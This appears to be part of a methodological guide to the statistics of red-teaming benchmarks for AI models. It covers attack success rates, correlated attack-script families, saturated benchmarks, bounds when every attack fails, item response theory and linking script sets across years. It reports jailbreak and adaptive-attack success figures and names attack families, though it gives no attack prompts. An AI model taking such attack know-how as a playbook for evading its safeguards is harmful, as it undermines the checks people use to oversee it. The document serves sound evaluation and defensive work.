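The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models, most of them run at four sampling settings. Eight of the configurations were non-reasoning versions of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 35% of the English prompts, while most other configurations failed on a few percent of prompts overall. If those eight account for many of the failures on every prompt, results on different prompts will correlate strongly, and the first dimension may mostly separate those eight from the rest. A set of models with similar failure rates could show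 more dimensions.

MultiJail's prompts and HarmBench's direct requests are mostly plain questions. XSafety also includes attacks such as goal hijacking, which may be another reason for its lower ratio. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether models that refuse to discuss weapons also refuse to help with fraud than of whether models that resist role-play also resist encoding.

Translation is the only technique Zhang and colleagues examined, and a single score wasn't enough to explain the results. All 16 Grok configurations failed most often in English, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Fitting these results required a separate adjustment for each AI model in each language, much like the family term in a testlet model. The evidence for a single dimension across subjects of harm is therefore fairly good, but the same shouldn't be assumed for attack families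 without a check.

### What an analyst with 100 scripts can test

The number of models limits these checks more than the number of scripts does.

| Models tested | Feasible check |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether one odds ratio fits all the families |
| About 5 | The same test for each pair, and whether families rank the models in roughly the same order |
| About 50 or more | A testlet model, average Q3 within and between families, and held-out prediction |
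| Several developers with ten or more models each | A rough screen for DIF |

The bottom two rows are rules of thumb. However many models are tested, it helps to choose the groups of scripts in advance, using the recorded techniques, because an unrestricted search for dimensions can overfit a small table. Even with 81 models, Stewart and colleagues got better predictions from three named types than from any number of unnamed dimensions.

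When testing predictions on held-out data, the analyst should hide whole families of attack scripts as well as single outcomes. If some role-play scripts remain in the training data, the statistical model can learn how each AI model handles role-play and use that to predict the hidden role-play outcomes. Hiding all the role-play scripts tests whether a model's resistance to other techniques predicts its resistance to role-play.

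When the families differ in technique, a testlet or interaction term is the safer default even if no check finds a problem.

### What to report when one score doesn't fit

If the check fails, the resistance score can't be read as a general trait, and anything that depends on reading it that way, such as choosing scripts adaptively, fails too. The attack success rate is still valid, since it is only an average over a stated mix of attacks. Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average was even slightly better than Ai2's multidimensional model at ranking AI models on hidden questions.

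One alternative to a single score is a profile, with a separate success rate for each attack family. This is most useful to a developer deciding what to fix, but ten scripts are too few to estimate one family's rate precisely. Three successes in ten give a 95% interval of about 11% to 60%. Partial pooling helps, and so does combining families into two or three broader groups, provided the analyst chooses the groups before seeing the results.

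The other option is a composite score with stated weights. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe.

Statistics can't determine how to weight the parts of a composite score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a composite of three refusal benchmarks was much easier to reproduce from 25 items after they reversed the scoring of the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. The correlation between the 25-item score and the full composite rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed composite is more coherent, but it is a worse guide to which model to use because it measures strictness, and a model could score higher by refusing harmless requests.

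The natural weight for an attack family is its likely share of real attacks. These shares are usually unknown, so the analyst should show how far the weights would have to change to reverse the result. With equal weights, the attack success rate is ten points lower for B than for A. The average gap is 13.3 points in B's favor outside family 9 and 20 points in A's favor within it. If the other nine families share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when family 9 makes up 40% of the attacks. A buyer who expects a smaller share than that would still prefer B on these results, though the same wide error bars apply.

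## Measuring models that resist nearly every script

Suppose model E withstands all 100 scripts. Its attack success rate is 0%, and both the usual formula and the bootstrap give a standard error of zero. The bootstrap does so because every resample contains only failed attacks. But a standard error of zero here doesn't mean the next script is certain to fail.

A benchmark is *saturated* when nearly all models pass (or fail) nearly all its scripts, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Saturation makes it harder to tell how safe a model is, and much harder to tell which of two models is safer.

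### How saturated safety benchmarks are

Stewart and colleagues found that three of HELM Safety's sets of harmful requests had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across the leaderboard's models, even when a response counted as safe only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score. HarmBench, the set they analyzed, had a pass rate of 0.67. They add that saturation depends on the models tested, so the three sets with higher pass rates may still work well for weaker models.

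Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people. Nineteen models scored above 0.95 on HarmBench, and none did on AIR-Bench 2024.

Developers' own tests show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of single-turn harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic again describes high rates of harmless responses to such requests in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Jailbreak tests can leave more room for measurable improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a later model could gain at most 8.5 percentage points on the same test.

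### What zero successes rule out

If the scripts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n scripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 100 scripts succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3.0%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Kaur gets an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, when none of AdvBench's 520 prompts succeeds.

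Model E's scripts come in families, so 3% is too optimistic for new families. An analyst can't tell from this data how far off it is, because 100 identical outcomes contain no information about the correlation within families. The analyst has to estimate that correlation from other models or assume the worst case.

Using model A's effective sample size of 18 gives an upper bound of 15%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. The beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 10% with the same correlation of about 0.5.

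The worst case is that each family either always works or never does. The benchmark then contains only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26%. Correlation within families can't push the bound higher, because if a family's scripts succeed at rate p, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is never more than 1 − p. This assumes the ten families are a random sample of the families that matter.

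| Treatment of the 100 failed attacks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 independent scripts | 3% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.5 | 10% |
| Effective sample of 18 | 15% |
| Ten families, any correlation | 26% |

Spreading the same 100 scripts over 50 families would lower the worst-case bound from 26% to about 6%.

Judge errors also matter more at low success rates. If the judge catches only 65% of real successes, the 3% bound rises to about 4.5%. False alarms can also outnumber real successes. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the failures, 100 scripts produce about one real success and two false ones. People should therefore read every flagged response, which takes little time when there are only three.

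### Comparing two models near zero

Two models that resist nearly every script are very hard to rank. If both withstand at least 95 of the 100 scripts, the most lopsided possible result is five successful attacks on one model and none on the other. The exact version of McNemar's test gives this result a p-value of 0.06, so no result could show a significant difference between the models, even if the scripts are independent.

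Larger benchmarks have the same difficulty at lower rates. Kaur calculates that a benchmark the size of HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5% only 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

In absolute terms, low rates are easier to measure. With 100 independent scripts, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 1 point at a rate of 1%. But small absolute differences can matter. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.5% halves the number of successful attacks, which is a large improvement if attackers make millions of attempts. The small rise in Anthropic's figures from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 means that the share of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

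Item response theory measures this kind of relative difference because its scale is in log-odds. The table shows how its estimates become less precise as outcomes become more predictable, assuming independent scripts with a discrimination of 1.

| Chance that each script succeeds | Standard error of resistance with 100 scripts | Scripts needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
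| 20% | 0.25 | 156 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 526 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2,525 |

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses to work out how much more confident a clean result should make a buyer, which an upper bound doesn't show. Attacks succeed at rate p under the worrying hypothesis and at a lower rate rp under the reassuring one, where r might be one half.

The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ under the worrying hypothesis and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the reassuring one. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio

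Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of the worrying hypothesis after the test are its prior odds multiplied by Λ. Replacing one failed attack with a success multiplies Λ by (1 − rp)/[r(1 − p)], which is always greater than 1, so a clean result is the most reassuring one the benchmark can produce. Kaur calls the largest shift that any single result can cause the *evidential ceiling*.

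The next table applies this to 100 clean scripts for someone who initially gives each hypothesis a 50% probability. The last column uses an effective sample size of 18 to account roughly for families.

| Worrying rate | Reassuring rate | Belief in the worrying rate, independent scripts | Belief in the worrying rate, effective sample of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.4% | 27% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 7% | 39% |
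| 1% | 0.5% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 49% | 50% |

If all hundred scripts fail, that is strong evidence against a 10% success rate, provided the scripts are independent, but almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in a thousand.

The number of scripts needed follows from the same formula. To cut the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value, Λ must be no larger than τ. Taking logarithms, and using the approximation ln(1 − x) ≈ −x for small x, gives

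n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

If every script fails, it takes 458 independent scripts to cut the odds that a model's attack success rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten. For 0.1% rather than 0.05%, it takes 4,602.

Kaur's main result turns this around. If testers can afford at most N scripts, a clean result can reach the threshold τ only for rates above roughly

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With 100 independent scripts, testers can halve the odds only if the worrying rate is above about 1.4%. Even 100,000 scripts can't halve them for rates below 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, testers should look for other kinds of evidence rather than build larger benchmarks.

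The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. Release then makes sense only when the odds of the worrying hypothesis have fallen to 1 to 100. For a 1% rate, that takes 915 independent scripts.

The limit also depends on r, because it is harder to distinguish a rate from half that rate than from zero. If the reassuring hypothesis is perfect resistance, r is zero and Λ is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 scripts, Λ is about 5% when p is 3%, which is the same limit the rule of three gives.

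Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, which is true but easy to misread. In the example given, with 520 prompts, rates of 1% and 0.5% would produce about five and three failures. One failure is fewer than either, so it also favors the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. With 100 scripts and r of one half, a single successful attack is evidence for the worrying hypothesis only if the worrying rate is below about 1.4%.

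### Does item response theory separate the safest models?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory still distinguishes models when raw scores saturate. Their 67 high-scoring models on Anthropic Red Team have estimated resistances from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that models with scores as similar as 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart on this scale.

With 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 failures for one model and one for the other, so the raw counts already show a clear difference. Converting the scores to log-odds, without item response theory, gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. Much of the apparent gain in resolution therefore comes from using a scale that stretches differences near 100%.

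The prior has a large effect at the top of the range. Spagliardi and colleagues use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a resistance of 6.06 is six standard deviations from the prior mean. Their estimate of θ satisfies

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = θ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the model withstood item i and Pᵢ is the predicted chance that it would. At θ = 6.06, the weighted number of items withstood exceeds the prediction by 6.06. If the discriminations were all near 1, the fitted model would expect about seven failures from a model that had only one. At θ = 1.19 it would expect about 44 from a model that had 43.

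The prior pulls the safest models down and barely moves the others, so it narrows the spread between models rather than creating it. But the exact positions at the top depend heavily on the choice of prior, which is arbitrary.

Most of the 67 models score much closer together than the two extremes do. A score above 0.95 on 1,000 items means between 0 and 49 failures, which is only 50 possible counts, so some of the models must be tied. The two-parameter model can break these ties, but this is useful only if its discrimination estimates are accurate, and the earlier split-panel results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest they often aren't. A more convincing test would be to rank the 67 models on one random half of the items and check whether the other half gives a similar order.

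On a benchmark of 100 scripts, a model that fails once and a model that fails three times are 1.1 log-odds apart. Item response theory can give the two models different resistance scores, but the difference still comes from two scripts.

### Repeated attempts and harder scripts

Running a script many times helps if it has a small chance of success on each attempt. A script that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 39% of the time, which is close to the 50% that gives the most information. Recording the number of successes is better still, because it distinguishes a script that worked 20 times from one that worked once.

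Repeating attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attempt misses, but it doesn't always. VentureBeat reports that the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In coding environments, the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt in every case had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 attempts would be over 99%, so some cases must be much more resistant than others. When the same model operated a computer with extended reasoning, the rate was still 0% after 200 attempts, so that test remained saturated. Fixed scripts would probably gain less from repetition because they don't change after a failure, and repeating them adds no information about new families of attack.

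The other obvious remedy is to use harder scripts. For an early 2026 system card, Anthropic added experimental, harder sets of harmful and benign requests. The benign requests help detect blanket refusal. Results on a harder set can't be compared directly with old results until someone links the two sets.

A strong script can still be poor at telling models apart. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical red-team campaigns, counting each campaign as one trial because its prompts build on each other. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way.

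To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a *positive control*, a model they already know to be vulnerable. A control is just as useful for fixed scripts. If all 100 scripts also fail against a model with weak safeguards, then probably either the scripts are outdated or the judge is faulty, and E's clean result is little evidence that E resists attacks.

### Searching for items near even odds

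Testers can also look for items that suit each model's level of resistance. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, automate this with a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, released in May 2026. It covers refusal of harmful requests, unnecessary refusal of harmless ones, instruction following and resistance to pressure from the user to abandon a correct answer. For each of these:

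1. Nine reference models with downloadable weights attempt 500 candidate items, up to 40 times each.
2. The method keeps an item if at least one reference model passes between 20% and 80% of its attempts. For harmful requests, 293 of the 500 items remained.
3. A Rasch model estimates the difficulty of each remaining item, and these difficulties then stay fixed.
4. A new model takes an adaptive test drawn from these items.
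5. If its estimated resistance is well outside the range of the reference models, software searches for about 50 new items that it passes roughly half the time. The reference models attempt these too, which puts the new items on the existing scale.

The filter checks models individually because averages can mislead. If eight reference models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average pass rate is 89%, which looks reasonable. But those results fit any difficulty between the ninth model's resistance and that of the others.

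The scale was fairly stable when Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time. The order of the items hardly changed, and no omitted model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082. But some items shifted by more than ten units, and the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct.

Five other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were a harder test. On harmful requests, the reference models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, and three of the five new models were above that range. The short adaptive test differed from an estimate based on all 293 items by an average of 0.13 for the two models inside the range and 0.74 for the three above it.

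Adding new items brought the two estimates much closer together for one of those three models, Falcon-H1R-7B. Its estimates were 4.91 from the short test and 3.60 from the full set, and they became 3.12 and 3.28 when both included the new items. The estimates for phi-4 barely changed, from 2.76 and 2.19 to 2.80 and 2.26, and were still 0.54 apart. Their published standard errors are below 0.05, far too small to explain that gap, but they treat the item difficulties as known and assume that one resistance score fits every item.

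Using harder items also moves part of the measurement problem to the reference models, which rarely pass them. If a model with a resistance of 3.6 has even odds of passing an item, the most resistant reference model should pass it only about 7% of the time and the least resistant about 1%. Estimating the item's difficulty therefore takes many attempts. With 40 attempts per item, testing fifty new items on nine reference models takes 18,000 responses for each new model that is out of range.

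In this design, software picks attacks that a model resists about half the time, so about half the attacks succeed against every model, however safe it is. Researchers therefore can't compare models by attack success rate, only by their resistance estimates.

### Choosing scripts by their results

If researchers try to fix a saturated benchmark by keeping only the scripts that worked against one of the models being compared, they bias the comparison against that model. The outcomes for A and B show how large this bias can be.

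| Scripts kept | Success rate against A | Success rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 20% |
| The 30 that worked on A | 100% | 53% |
| The 20 that worked on B | 80% | 100% |
| The 34 that worked on at least one | 88% | 59% |

Selecting on A's results makes B look much safer, and selecting on B's results reverses the ranking.

Part of this bias comes from luck. Suppose we run 1,000 scripts once each on two identical models, and every attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. About 50 scripts will work on the first model, and only two or three of those will also work on the second. Rerunning those 50 scripts on the first model removes this difference, because their success rate falls to about 5%.

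Fresh attempts don't help if each model has its own lasting weaknesses. If a different 5% of scripts always works on each model, the selected scripts will keep working on the first model, even though both models are equally vulnerable overall.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation has produced a pattern like this. For one reference model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the search found harmful requests that it passed about half the time. From the model's resistance on the common scale, the Rasch model predicted that it would pass 83% of them. The average prediction across all nine reference models was 59%, and for several it was close to 50%, so the mismatch was concentrated in a few models. Wang and colleagues treat these cases as poor fits of the Rasch model, and a search that picks out a model's particular weaknesses could produce such misfits.

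The safest approach is to choose scripts by testing them on models outside the comparison, preferably several from different developers. Keeping only scripts that worked on at least one of the two compared models is also defensible if the candidates were written without access to either. Dropping the scripts that failed on both raises both success rates, but it keeps every script on which the models differ, so McNemar's test gives the same result as it would on the full set. If testers search for new scripts against the compared models themselves, they should put the same effort into each model and report which search produced each script.

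## Comparing results from different sets of scripts

Last year, attacks succeeded against model A 30% of the time. Suppose that this year the testers run 100 different scripts against a newly released model, F, and 20% succeed. F may be more resistant than A, or this year's scripts may be weaker, and the testers can't tell which from the two rates alone.

The same problem arises whenever a benchmark changes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face replaced the questions on its leaderboard with harder ones, and estimates of general ability from the two versions were not comparable. The paper suggests building a common scale using Big Bench, a test that appears partly in both versions.

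### Equating and linking

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different versions of a test. *Linking* means placing results from two versions on a common scale. *Equating* is stricter and adjusts the scores so that people can use them interchangeably. In 2000 the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five conditions for equating, which Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* also discusses. For attack scripts, these conditions would mean the following.

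- **Same construct.** Both sets measure the same kind of resistance. A set of role-play prompts and a set of attacks on agents with software tools probably don't.
- **Equal reliability.** Both sets are equally precise. Scores from 20 scripts contain more luck than scores from 100, and no conversion can remove it.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score from the old set to the new one and back again returns the original score. Ordinary regression fails this condition because it pulls predictions toward the average in both directions.
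- **Equity.** It makes no difference to a model which set it faces. A developer who had patched last year's scripts would prefer last year's set.
- **Population invariance.** The same conversion works for every group of models, including those of different developers.

The equity condition comes from Frederic Lord, who showed that it holds exactly only if both tests are free of error or are already equivalent, which makes equating unnecessary. Exam boards therefore accept an approximation, which can be close because they write each new version to match the last. Red-team benchmarks instead change to include new techniques and drop old ones that no longer work. So linking is usually the most testers can hope for, and they shouldn't treat a linked score as the score a model would have had on the other set.

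### What the two sets can share

To link two sets of results, the analyst needs something they have in common. If testers have run every model on both sets of scripts, the analyst can compare any two models on the same scripts and hardly needs a link. Otherwise, there are two main designs. With *common scripts*, or anchors, this year's set includes some of last year's scripts. With *common models*, testers run a few models on both sets.

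Li and colleagues calibrated large tests in pieces, using shared models to put the pieces on a common scale. Fitting all 5,600 questions of one test at once would have taken too much computation, so they split them into 50 subsets and fitted each separately, which gave each subset its own scale. All 3,467 models in the calibration had answered every question, so Li and colleagues could align the subsets by matching the average and spread of the models' abilities. They note that human examinees, unlike language models, get tired and rarely answer every question. This is an unusually easy case, though, because the subsets came from one test and shared thousands of models.

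*Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes two other options for exam boards. One is to assume that the two groups of test-takers are equally able. That would be wrong for last year's and this year's models, since developers try to make each generation safer. The other is to adjust for background information, such as school grades or scores on another test. For models, this could be results on another safety benchmark. But in the paper's simulations, the adjustment could introduce bias if the other test had also changed between the groups, so that test might need equating first.

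### An example with five anchors

Suppose the testers kept five of last year's scripts in this year's set. They used the Rasch model to calibrate last year's set on a panel of older models and this year's on a panel of newer ones. Since each panel's average resistance is set to zero by convention, a script's difficulty will be lower this year if the newer models are more resistant.

| Anchor script | Difficulty last year | Difficulty this year | Drop |
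|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **−0.2** | **0.8** |

*Mean linking* adds the average drop to every resistance and difficulty on this year's scale:

θ(last year's scale) = θ(this year's scale) + 0.80.

But anchor 5 fell by 1.7, about three times as much as the others, because developers trained the newer models against it. It is now weaker relative to the other attacks. Without it, the average drop is 0.575. Keeping it adds 0.225 to every new model's estimated resistance, as if training against one script had made the models more resistant to all of them.

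A model with a true success rate of 30% would appear to have a rate of about 25.5%, an error of close to five percentage points. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that scores on a set of trust benchmarks changed by an average of 8 points between one generation of open chat models and the next. A five-point error could hide much of a change that size, or account for much of an apparent one. Exam boards often use a far stricter standard, as do Vařejková and colleagues, under which a difference of half a reported score point is large enough to matter.

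The error can also change a ranking. Suppose A has a resistance of 1.1 on last year's scale and F has 0.4 on this year's. With all five anchors, F's converted resistance is 1.2, slightly above A's. Without anchor 5, it is 0.975, slightly below A's. F had the lower success rate mostly because this year's scripts were weaker.

### Other ways to calculate the link

Mean linking assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. *Mean-sigma linking* also estimates a stretch, k, from the standard deviations of the anchor difficulties:

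k = SD(last year) / SD(this year)

θ(last year's scale) = k·θ(this year's scale) + c,

where c makes the averages match. Without anchor 5, k is 1.01 and c is 0.58, which is almost the same as mean linking. With it, k is 1.27 and c is 0.85. A new model with a resistance of 1 then converts to 2.13 instead of 1.58, while one with a resistance of −1 converts to about −0.4 either way. The weakened anchor was one of the strongest attacks, so it stretches the upper part of the scale and flatters the most resistant new models most.

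*Characteristic-curve* methods compare predicted outcomes instead of difficulties. They plot the anchors' predicted chances of being withstood against resistance, then choose k and c so that the curves from the two calibrations match as closely as possible. Haebara's method matches the curves script by script. The Stocking–Lord method adds the curves together first, so it matches the total number of anchors that a model is predicted to withstand. Both methods use the discriminations as well as the difficulties, which can help or hurt when panels are small. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) calibrated translated versions of the same math problems separately on about 100 models. Agreement between languages was about 0.53 for difficulties but only 0.19 for discriminations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

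In *joint calibration*, the analyst fits one statistical model to both years' results and gives each anchor a single difficulty, which avoids a separate linking step. But every new set of scripts changes all the old estimates. *Fixed-parameter calibration* keeps the anchors at their old difficulties and estimates difficulties only for the new scripts.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) compared these last two approaches on ordinary question sets, adding one set at a time. With 100 anchors per set, both produced rankings that correlated at 0.94 with the full results for six well-known tests. Fixed-parameter calibration did this without rerunning old models. Anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than the most discriminating items alone. But on those six tests, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only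 with about 100.

Habba and colleagues added the sets in random order, so we can learn little from their experiment about anchors that developers train against between versions. None of these methods corrects for that training by itself. Holding anchor 5 at its old difficulty of 2.0, for example, would still give new models too much credit for withstanding it.

### Finding anchors that have drifted

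A simple check with five anchors is to leave each one out in turn. Leaving out anchor 5 gives a shift of 0.575, while leaving out any of the others gives 0.85 or slightly more. The analyst can also use the median drop, which is 0.6 here and barely depends on anchor 5.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of check for the Duolingo English Test. The software fits a provisional mean-sigma link, removes the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and refits the link, up to five times. It then uses a version of Haebara's method that limits the influence of remaining misfits. The linked item locations correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. But Duolingo had tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each quarter.

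With small panels, it is hard to tell real drift from noise. Anchor 5 fell by 1.125 more than the average of the other four. If each panel had 50 models, the standard error of that difference would be at least 0.54, so the difference would be at most 2.1 standard errors from zero. That is weak evidence of drift when the analyst has picked the most extreme of five anchors. With 200 models per panel, the difference could be about four standard errors from zero. With five models per panel, the standard error would be at least 1.7, and even a drop this large would look like chance.

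The same noise affects the comparison between A and F. With four good anchors and two panels of 50 models, the shift has a standard error of about 0.24, and the estimate of each model's resistance has a standard error of at least 0.2. If these errors are independent, the difference between A and F has a standard error of at least 0.37, so the data can't show which model is more resistant, whether or not anchor 5 is included. Jewsbury and colleagues recalculate the link for each of 200 random draws of the item parameters, which carries the uncertainty in the link through to the final results. An analyst who treats the shift as a known number will report intervals that are too narrow.

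An anchor dropped from the link should stay in the benchmark. F really does withstand that script better, so the result should still count toward F's attack success rate. The analyst should set the rule for dropping anchors in advance and report the comparison with and without the dropped anchors.

### Why public attacks make poor anchors

Statistical checks look for anchors whose results change differently from the rest. They work badly when many anchors change in the same direction, which is likely with public attacks because patches only make them weaker. One patch can also weaken a whole family of attacks, so five anchors built on one template are little better than one. If developers weakened all the anchors equally, the results would look exactly like a general rise in resistance.

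A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how quickly the checks can fail. They compared languages rather than years, and needed anchor prompts that were equally difficult in each language. They started with 315 prompts and discarded those that nearly every model passed or failed. They then used Lord's chi-squared statistic, which measures how much an item's parameters differ between two groups, to select the 40 prompts that differed least between English and the other languages. To test this procedure, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted and counted how many of those were among the 40 anchors.

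| Prompts that shifted | Bad anchors if chosen at random | Bad anchors when shifts go both ways | Bad anchors when all shifts go one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 1% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% |

When the shifts went both ways, they mostly canceled out, and the procedure worked even with half the prompts affected. When they all went the same way, the procedure was little better than random choice with 40% of the prompts affected and worse than random with 50%. Zhang and colleagues regard one-way shifts as the worst case for languages, and the shifts in their own data were split about 59 to 41 between the two directions. For patched attacks, one-way shifts are more realistic.

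Private anchors are better because developers can't train against scripts they haven't seen. They should come from several families and cover a wide range of difficulty. They become less reliable with use, because running a private script through a company's interface sends it to that company, which may keep a copy. Testers can hold some anchors back for the next version or run the most valuable ones only under agreements that forbid training on them.

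### Rerunning old models

If A is still available, the best solution is to run it on this year's scripts. That takes 100 runs and allows a paired comparison with F, without needing anchors, a scale or the assumption that one resistance score fits every attack. It also shows how well the two models withstand current attacks, which is what a buyer is most likely to want to know.

If A is no longer available, other old models can link the two scales. Suppose three of them have resistances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on last year's scale and −0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 on this year's. The average difference is 0.57, and adding it to F's resistance puts F on last year's scale. The advantage over anchor scripts is that a model with fixed weights can't learn to resist anything new. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (Wang and colleagues) uses its reference models in the same way.

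The link can still be biased even when it uses common models. If testers kept the new scripts because they worked on the old models, the scripts will look stronger than they are, and F will seem more resistant than it is. The link also assumes that the old models' relative resistance to last year's attacks carries over to this year's.

Companies also retire models, or change them without changing their names. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose checking for such changes by saving a model's responses to a chosen set of items and comparing them with later responses. The tester first has to measure how much the responses normally vary when the model hasn't changed. Testers can avoid these problems by keeping copies of models with downloadable weights, so it makes sense to include several such models in every benchmark from the start, even if nobody plans to buy them.

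A change of judge can look like a change in the models. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of items with human labels and regularly having the current judge score some of them. Since the set is fixed, any change in these scores must come from the judge. For attack scripts, the testers could save last year's responses and have this year's judge score them again. They should do this before calculating any link.

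### How many common models a link needs

Published links between results from different sets of tests often depend on very few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress up to August 2026. One case was the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a system completes half the time. METR had revised its tasks, and only seven systems in the audit had results from both version 1.0 and version 1.1.

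Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one and estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At the estimated slope, if one system's horizon is eight times another's on the old version, it would be about 12 times the other's on the new one. Joining the two series with a constant factor would therefore misstate the rate of progress.

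Costa acknowledges that the regression treats the old scores as free of error. This has little effect on the slope here, because the published interval implies that the points lie very close to a line. Regressing the old scores on the new ones instead would change the slope by only about 2%. The small number of systems is a more serious limitation. With seven systems, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a slope of 1 only if that difference was about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference with the same probability would take about 31 common systems if the noise and spread of scores stayed the same.

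Costa's other example links MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, through six common systems. Detecting a 10% difference in this example would take about 23 common systems. The slope also depended on the units. It was 0.98 in log-odds, which looks like a simple shift, but 1.31 in percentage points. Because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, Costa treats the comparison as a test of linking assumptions rather than as equating.

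These numbers depend on how widely the common models' scores are spread, because a wider spread gives a more precise estimate of the stretch between two sets of attack scripts. But a team with five common models can't estimate the stretch with any confidence. It is better off estimating only the shift, and comparing only models whose resistance falls within the range of the common ones.

### Linking whole benchmarks

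The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, applies common-model linking to 41 benchmarks of general ability. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through a chain of other models that links their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to strengthen these chains.

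According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the public index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them.

The index lets people follow progress over periods in which individual benchmarks become saturated. It is least reliable at linking the newest and hardest benchmarks to the others. Few models do well on those benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard they are. A new set of attack scripts would also be hard to link to other sets if almost every model withstood it or almost every model failed it. One scale also doesn't fit all models equally well. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, so the choice of benchmarks can favor one developer.

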